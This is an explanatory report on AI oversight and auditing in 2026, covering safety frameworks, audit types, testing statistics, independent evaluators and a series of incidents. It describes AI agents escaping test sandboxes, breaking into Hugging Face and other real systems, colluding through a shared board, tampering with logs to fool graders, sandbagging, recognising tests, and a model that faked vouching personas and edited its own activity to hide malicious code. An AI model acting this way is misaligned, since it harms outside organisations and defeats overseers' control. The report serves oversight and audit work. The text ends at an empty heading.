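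OpenAI paused training in September, which Altman and Brockman later cited as a competitive disadvantage. GPT-6.1 Astra then failed internal safety tests, and Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the model's October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

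These are failures of control, not signs of a dangerous new skill. OpenAI's published levels for loss of control were still mostly "exploratory" in May, so the decision probably rested on more detailed internal standards. OpenAI could also give up the product that failed the test without losing its place in the market, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic has acted at an earlier stage, delaying pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training, by six weeks. That delay comes before there is a model that could break in anywhere, whereas a release review would have come too late to prevent the summer's break-ins, which happened during testing.

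### What NIST and ISO ask for

Companies don't have to invent these processes from nothing. NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, with four functions. For the pump tool, they would work roughly like this:

- **Govern:** the company decides who is responsible for the tool's risks and who can stop its release.
- **Map:** the team works out where utilities will use the tool, what could go wrong and how people will oversee it.
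- **Measure:** testers find out how often the tool gives dangerous advice and how often operators catch it.
- **Manage:** the company decides which risks to reduce first, and makes sure that somebody can disengage or deactivate a tool that misbehaves.

NIST doesn't inspect companies or certify that they follow its AI Risk Management Framework. But in 2023, Microsoft promised to state in customer contracts that its practices align with the framework. A customer could then claim breach of contract, although it would have to show that Microsoft had departed from a fairly general set of recommendations.

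ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to run its AI work. The company must assess risks and effects on people, train its staff, audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. Unlike NIST's framework, the standard allows for certification by an outside body. Microsoft has had products certified under it, while OpenAI says only that the standard informs its approach.

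A certificate shows that a company manages its AI in an organised way within the part of the business it chose to have certified, but not that a particular model is safe. Neither document sets the share of dangerous recommendations that operators must catch, or a limit on the risk of losing control. A company could keep perfect records of its decision to release a dangerous model and still satisfy most of the provisions in the two documents.

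### Where the process is weakest

**Deadlines** leave reviewers little time. Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, or about ten every working day. Many were probably small changes, but reviewers still have to spot the few larger ones. Frequent releases cause a similar problem for external reviewers. When Anthropic sends a Risk Report for full external review, it asks for public comments within 30 days. If a developer released a new model every month, each review would finish just as the next model came out.

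A team in a hurry may also revise a model and test it again until it passes. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe model one time in ten. If the team makes five attempts without really fixing the fault, and each result is independent, the chance of at least one pass is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41 per cent

The company should therefore record every attempt, not just the successful one, and keep some tests that the people training the model never see.

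**The people who approve AI releases have a commercial incentive to do so.** Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's management approve the releases that bring in their companies' revenue. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is supposed to counter this incentive, but the same person also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and is among those who receive complaints about breaches. About once a year, Anthropic pays an outside firm to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. A stronger arrangement would let the second line (risk and compliance staff) block a release until the board had heard both sides, so that no single executive could overrule a safety objection.

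**Companies can change their own rules.** Anthropic's scaling policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The board must approve each change after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer reviews changes to its frontier framework, and the company may publish them up to 30 days after adopting them. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

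Companies sometimes need to rewrite their rules. eWeek reports that by August 2026, OpenAI considered the framework it had written in 2023 obsolete for models that can hack by themselves. Keeping the old rules would not have made anyone safer. The danger is that a company will loosen a rule just as a valuable model is about to fail it. A company could prevent this by setting the rules for each model before training starts. It could later make the tests for that model stricter, but any easier version would apply only to the next model.

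## Who checks, and what can an audit show?

Outsiders have little reason to trust rules that a company writes, applies and revises by itself, so developers have begun to let others check. Companies and journalists tend to call all these checks audits, although some show much less than others. Suppose a developer sells water utilities an agent that proposes pump settings, and promises that no setting will change until an operator approves it. An outsider could check that promise in four ways.

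### Four kinds of check

| Check | What the checker does | What a good result shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of the management system | Reads the developer's policies and confirms that somebody is responsible for the approval rule | The developer runs its AI work in an organised way | The approval step in this product may be badly designed |
| Audit of a control's design | Studies how the approval step works on a particular day | The step would stop an unapproved change if it worked as described | Staff may have switched it off a week later |
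| Audit of a control's operation | Takes a sample of changes from the past six months and looks for an operator's approval of each | The step worked for the changes in the sample | Other changes may lack approval, and operators may have approved without reading |
| Direct testing of the model | Tries to get the agent to change a setting without approval | How often the agent did so in those tests | The agent may act differently in situations nobody tried |

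An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the management system. Accountants have long distinguished between how a control is designed and how it operates. In SOC 2, an American scheme for examining technology suppliers, a Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

The period matters because controls can fail without anyone noticing. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content. The company then revised one of its earlier chemical and biological risk ratings for the worse. An auditor who looked only at the filter's design might well have approved it.

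Even an audit of operation can miss failures if it checks only a sample. If 5 per cent of setting changes went through without approval, an auditor who checked 25 changes at random would have a 28 per cent chance of finding no unapproved changes (0.95²⁵ = 0.28).

Some new schemes combine these checks. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an American assessment firm describes one that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she benefits if the market grows, but the combination makes sense because the examination would cover the approval step and the tests would cover attempts by an agent to bypass it.

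### How much a clean test result proves

Suppose testers give the pump agent 300 different opportunities to change a setting without approval, and it never does. That doesn't make its failure rate zero. If the true rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would be only 5 per cent likely:

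(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an agent passes all 300 tests, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. This means that an agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing them all. Lowering the limit to 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

A utility might find a 1 per cent rate of unapproved changes far too high. If its agent made 200 decisions a day, it would make two unapproved changes every day. At 0.01 per cent, it would make one every 50 days.

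If there is a single failure, testers would need more tests, 473 in total, to support the same 1 per cent limit. They should also set the number of tests in advance, or they could keep testing until the average looked good.

The tests must also be independent. Suppose the testers invented ten situations and reworded each of them 30 times. If the wording never affects what the agent does, the 300 runs count as only ten tests, and the limit is 26 per cent. Inventing thousands of situations that differ in ways that matter is much harder than running a test thousands of times. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can put a model in every environment it might encounter.

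### When a model recognises the test

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Only 30 of the 300 tests then show how it behaves when it thinks the pumps are real, and the limit rises from 1 per cent to 9.5 per cent. If it recognises every test, even 30,000 clean results place no limit on its failure rate at the utility. The testers can't correct for this, because they don't know how many tests it recognised.

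Anthropic considers test recognition a problem with its own models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the models may recognise tests more consistently than the company's researchers believe, and that its methods for measuring this are imperfect. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Models might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill, because somebody told them to or because they wanted to escape closer monitoring.

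Models that know they are being tested may behave worse than they do in real use. OpenAI studied models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One explanation is that a model's guess about a test's purpose affects what it does. Models that scored better in tests still tended to do better in real use, so tests can help a utility choose between two agents, even if they can't show how often the better one will fail.

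OpenAI also monitors models during training and in real use, and has AI agents try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it can detect a failure only after it happens, and the monitor can miss it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report about misalignment. This is the danger that models might act against their developer's intentions when the stakes are high. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

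*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed Anthropic's argument but did not test its models or audit its monitoring. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

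Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests its case on several claims, which fall into three groups:

- **Capability:** the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skill to do serious harm without getting caught.
- **Alignment:** known misalignment should cause little harm, and severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.
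- **Safeguards:** monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment. For the severe, unnoticed kind, Anthropic considers this only "somewhat likely".

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But Jurkovic and colleagues based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version included examples, withheld from the public, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

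Limited capability is the most reassuring of the three because it doesn't depend on the other two. If an agent at a water utility can't work out how to change the pump controller unnoticed, the town is fairly safe from a covert attack, even if the agent has bad intentions and nobody reads the logs carefully. The case for good intentions relies heavily on observing how models behave, which is weaker evidence if a model can recognise tests, and the case for safeguards relies on monitoring that METR had just found reason to doubt.

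This reassurance may not last. Anthropic itself says that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities could change suddenly as models grow. A finding that July's models were too weak to cause a catastrophe is little evidence about later ones. By the time METR published its review on 20 October, Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

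### Evaluators inside the company

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement with METR. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

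Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim of independent evaluation is to close the gap between what a company and its evaluators understand about the company's systems. The company can't publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see more of it and give the public their conclusions.

Outside scrutiny can help uncover incidents before evaluators have read any records. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its models' work for cases in which the models had got into other organisations' systems, and found three. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, it found a fourth case in a set of records that the first search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

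Anthropic then searched 481 million records, and software flagged 9.2 million for review. Six people each reading one record a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 3,000 working days to read them all. Anthropic had Claude read them instead. This was probably the only practical option, but it means that part of the evidence about Claude comes from Claude's own review. An evaluator could reduce this problem by having another developer's model reread a sample.

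Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs similarly objects to the size of METR's team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up. He still prefers the arrangement to none. The findings will be most useful if METR states clearly which parts of the company its staff didn't reach.

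METR's next review, on 5 November, suggests what closer access can add. It covered the danger that AI will automate AI research, and METR's staff saw extensive unpublished data as well as the private report. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this danger by then.

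Readers of the November work had to take more on trust, though, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, according to a METR disclosure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw a great deal in November, whereas in October it had seen little and Anthropic redacted nothing from its review. Deeper access will often lead to more redaction, because the most revealing information about a model also tends to be the most commercially sensitive.

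Other developers have gone less far. In February and March 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. In November, OpenAI introduced what Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded evaluators".

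### Britain's interrupted access

Governments also test models, and they don't depend on a developer for income. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, usually tests the leading American models before release, but in September 2026 several were released without this testing.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving the institute early access, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic said no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request became public around the release of Claude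 Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The interruption was short and partial. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. That month Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

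Its access still rests on voluntary agreements with developers. A country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", Narayan said in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express). Timing also matters, because if the institute finds before release that a model will help an attacker break into pump controllers, the developer can fix it first, while a month after release an attacker may already have used it.

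### Who chooses the auditor, who pays and who publishes

The six companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December to engage external auditors, but Stan notes that those auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published milestones do not name an auditor, and by early December no one appears to have announced that one had been engaged specifically for the accord.

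Anthropic comes closest. It cited its pledge under the accord when it announced METR's access, and it also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Any of the three might count as the "auditor or evaluator" that the accord requires. But SecureBio, for example, is reviewing only the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's report, so its work alone wouldn't cover controls that stop agents from breaking into other systems.

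The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, which Desai calls a critical gap. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it now reviews, or agree to a scope that leaves out the biggest risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and reports that state what the assessment didn't cover.

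**Choice of auditor** is perhaps the hardest of these problems to solve voluntarily. NDTV reports that experts are worried about Anthropic and OpenAI picking their own reviewers. A developer that can pick its evaluator can avoid one with a reputation for harsh findings. Financial auditing offers a partial remedy. Since 2002, companies listed in the United States have had to let the board's audit committee, rather than executives, appoint the financial auditor. Under the accord, board committees receive the AI auditor's reports, and companies could also let them choose the auditor.

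An auditing firm that earns a third of its income from one developer will find it hard to publish a report that might end the contract. Anthropic says evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But even an evaluator that takes no fee needs the company's permission to see its systems, and may soften a criticism to keep that access. Appointing evaluators for a fixed term that the company couldn't end early would help.

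Publication rights differ between Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of their work, but they can challenge the redactions publicly. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights, and Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices.

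The company agreed to these terms after some resistance. NDTV carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR's own proposals to developers also included private interviews with staff and timely publication. Delays deserve as much attention as vetoes, since a company could make a critical report almost harmless by holding it back until the next model came out.

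### Checking a company against its own framework

A reviewer can also check whether a company followed its own safety framework, which is a simpler question than whether a model is safe. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues argue that such reviews can make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and give outsiders some assurance. The drawbacks include expense, the risk of leaks and damage to a company's reputation. The paper breaks the design of a review into practical questions, such as who carries it out, what information the reviewer sees, how much becomes public and what the company must do with the findings. It offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each.

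None of these options can achieve more than the precision of the rule allows. A reviewer can easily check whether Anthropic published a Risk Report every three to six months, as it committed to do, and whether the chief executive signed a decision that the report was adequate. But to decide whether the report was adequate, the reviewer must make the same difficult judgement about the model that the company made, and Anthropic's yearly outside check does not include that judgement.

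Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the science does not yet support the way people talk about auditing and verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that companies rarely make structured, standardised safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests.

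Her objection applies less to routine promises. Finding that a company skipped a test is important even if nobody knows how good the test was. Companies could make more of their promises checkable by including numbers and dates. For example, a reviewer with reliable records could check a promise that a person will look at 95 per cent of serious alerts within an hour, but not a promise of "robust monitoring".

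### Records that a company can't quietly change

Most audits depend on records the company keeps, which someone with enough access could alter. A tamper-evident log makes alterations visible by using a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding another text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

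Each entry's fingerprint covers the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprintₙ = hash(fingerprintₙ₋₁ + entryₙ)

Suppose the utility's log shows that the agent proposed a higher pressure at 02:10, the operator rejected it at 02:11, and the pump sped up anyway at 02:12. If someone later changes "rejected" to "approved", the 02:11 entry no longer matches its fingerprint. If they replace that fingerprint too, the 02:12 fingerprint no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

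Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint so that the forged log is consistent. To prevent this, the utility or its supplier can send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour. The auditor doesn't need to see the entries, so the company can't object that this would expose trade secrets. If the auditor later asks for the full log, recalculates the fingerprints and gets a different result, somebody has changed an entry.

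The AI must not control the log either. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should treat the systems that record and display an AI's actions as critical to security. Current models are still fairly bad at hiding what they do, and the incidents of 2026 left plenty of evidence. Rein also recommends distrusting anything a possibly hostile AI has written, including its reasoning. An agent might put text into its own record that misleads an automated reviewer, and the chain of fingerprints would preserve that text unchanged.

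A chain can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that every action has an entry. Finding a missing entry, as with the gap in Microsoft's Copilot log, takes a second record, ideally from equipment that neither the agent nor its developer controls. If the log lists 212 changes to the pump's settings and the pump's own counter records 215, auditors know to ask about the three missing changes.

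## What did the incidents of 2026 show about human control?

Much of what people know about the AI incidents of 2026 comes from companies rereading old logs. In the spring and summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during tests of the models' hacking ability. Developers turn off some safeguards for these tests to find out the most a model can do. They rely instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the model away from real systems.

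### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they instead left messages for one another on a shared internal server and used previously unknown flaws in its software to reach the internet.

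They were looking for the answers to the test and guessed that the AI platform Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its servers and copied some private data. They also used accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI (2026).

Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Breaking into Hugging Face did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer through simpler cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found it.

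OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test. They advised that it didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** after an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the shared server. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests two days later.
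- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the break-in. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** an alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. The next day OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

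The sandbox failed first, and staff had seen signs of this more than six weeks before the break-in. In much of its other work, OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning, but it did not use them in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI refined its monitoring with hindsight, so this is weak evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar problem.

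Shutting everything down also took time, and it depended on OpenAI knowing everything that was still in use. OpenAI stopped the active tests soon after the alert on 19 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors during any training or testing with tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they now have to justify continuing the work rather than pausing it. The alert on 27 June was genuine, so staff would have been expected to pause the test if this rule had existed then and covered it.

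*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days that three outside researchers spent at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents had used the message board, and some had tried to tamper with logs to fool the scoring program. OpenAI found that these attempts didn't alter the logs its monitors see, and found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people.

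Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but not the warnings in May and June, or the days after it when OpenAI still didn't know its models were involved. Researchers limited to those dates could explain what the agents did, but not why people let the tests continue.

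### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Within two days it had found six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company notified the organisations on 27 July, and that the two it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

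Claude was supposed to attack a simulated network run by Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open, so it could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked the connection properly beforehand, and nobody was watching the runs closely enough to notice.

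The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published the package. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before the hosting site took it down. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, though by then it had scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broken into one. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but cautioned that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

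At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed two faults in the models, which closing the open connection would not fix. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

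Anthropic paused its cyber tests and built an automated filter that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that the environment is isolated before every test and to confirm that the task is possible. It asked them to tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the first is still a clear instruction if somebody has left a connection open.

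SecurityWeek reports that the fourth intrusion, which Anthropic found in August, also happened in one of Irregular's tests. METR is investigating all four. Anthropic agreed to let METR interview employees and read records from outside the period of the incidents, so METR has more scope to examine people's decisions than it had at OpenAI.

In October, Anthropic disclosed less serious cases, some involving American government websites. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, was practising tasks on random web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, which they marked as spam. Anthropic found these cases in late September, told the agencies and the White House, and restricted its models' internet access during testing, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried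 out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

### The British tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in its own tests on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions that nobody had asked for, aimed at real people and organisations.

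In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented people to vouch for the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

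AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't escape from its sandbox, but it hadn't limited what they could do online. It also hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it didn't expect models with alignment training to need that instruction. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

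General security monitoring triggered an alert on 28 July, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. It briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Pinsent Masons. It also notified GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and published an account of the incident a week later. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

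### One testing company, four developers

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service. Meta said it was investigating and blamed a mistake by Irregular that had given the model internet access. Irregular said the fault was the same one Anthropic had disclosed and did not involve a sandbox escape, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Two days later, Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg questioning Meta's safeguards.

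Google's case also came from a test run by Irregular. In May, a Gemini model got into three companies' systems, stopping each time when it determined that the company was real. Google knew by July but did not disclose the intrusions until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them (Willison, 2026, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*). Google said it had not disclosed them earlier because the model had done no harm and had ended each intrusion itself. In another of Irregular's tests, an OpenAI model had attacked a real website.

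The four competing developers all relied on the same supplier to keep their models off the internet. A single mistake could affect all four, so each developer needs to test a supplier's isolation for itself.

### Why 0.002 per cent and 8 per cent are not comparable

Anthropic's first three incidents in 141,006 runs give a rate of about 0.002 per cent, and AISI's ten runs in 122 give a rate of about 8 per cent. AISI's rate is about 4,000 times as high, but for several reasons this doesn't mean that its agents misbehaved 4,000 times as often.

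The figures measure different things. Anthropic's three incidents took place in six runs, so its rate per run is about 0.004 per cent. More importantly, Anthropic counted successful break-ins, while AISI counted any unrequested action against outsiders, including failed attempts. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's figure might be close to zero.

The runs also gave the models very different opportunities. AISI's agents all had internet access and a hard task, which errors in the instructions sometimes made harder. Anthropic searched runs where Claude could have had internet access, across many tests and models. BTW Media points out that 141,006 is the number of runs reviewed and shouldn't be used to calculate a failure rate. If, for example, only 1,000 of those runs combined an open connection with a target that Claude couldn't reach as intended, six bad runs would be 0.6 per cent of them.

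AISI's 8 per cent depends heavily on its choice of models too. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, or 21 per cent, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. Some agents also found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. Neither percentage can show how often an agent would misbehave in a customer's office.

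### Containment, monitoring and disclosure

These cases involve three kinds of fault, which are relevant to different promises. Containment failed when OpenAI's sandbox had unknown flaws, when Irregular left a connection open and when AISI set no limits online. In the White House accord, companies promised that models will not get into technical systems in unintended ways. They signed it after these incidents, so the incidents didn't break that promise, but they show that keeping it will take a lot of work.

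Monitoring failed when nobody noticed what the models were doing, or when people noticed and didn't act. These failures are relevant to the accord's promise to monitor models during training, and to every promise that people can stop an AI system. Disclosure failed when a company knew and kept quiet, which is relevant to the 2023 commitment to share information about risks with governments and other companies, and to the Paris Call's plans for reporting serious incidents.

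The dates help to separate slow monitoring from slow disclosure:

| Case | When it happened | When the developer or tester knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three intrusions | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | July | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare statistics | 18 June | August | Late September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
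| AISI, public software project and others | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest intrusion but less than a week to publish it, so its main fault was in monitoring. Google's delay after discovery was a disclosure fault. Its reason for silence is unconvincing, because companies that assess their own intrusions will usually conclude that they were harmless.

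The Australian case combined both faults. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the government only on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event, by emailing a publicly listed address. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October and promised immediate notification in future and a review of tests back to November 2025.

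OpenAI also left others to find some of its agents' activity. In September, outside researchers reported that in May its agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Willison writes that the foundation that runs Wikipedia then checked its own sites and found unauthorised edits and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. The US government now requires AI companies to notify those affected.

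### Did the models reach critical infrastructure?

None of these disclosures reports that a model got into a power, water or transport system, or any operational technology. The nearest case is the Medicare website. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw unpublished totals and internal file names, but that the site held no individual patient or financial records. In Georgia, Claude obtained election results that the state normally charges for. They came from a public data service, not the voter registration system, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Reportedly Accessed Paywalled Georgia Election Data Ahead of Midterms*.

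Hugging Face and the Medicare website could both count as critical infrastructure under the broad American list of sectors, although neither incident interrupted an essential service.

Luck played a part in which companies were affected. One became a target because its name matched a fictional company in Irregular's test, and another was among roughly 9,000 that a model scanned. No safeguard kept the models away from utilities. The Claude models got in through basic weaknesses that a small water utility may well have too.

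### Two readings of the same events

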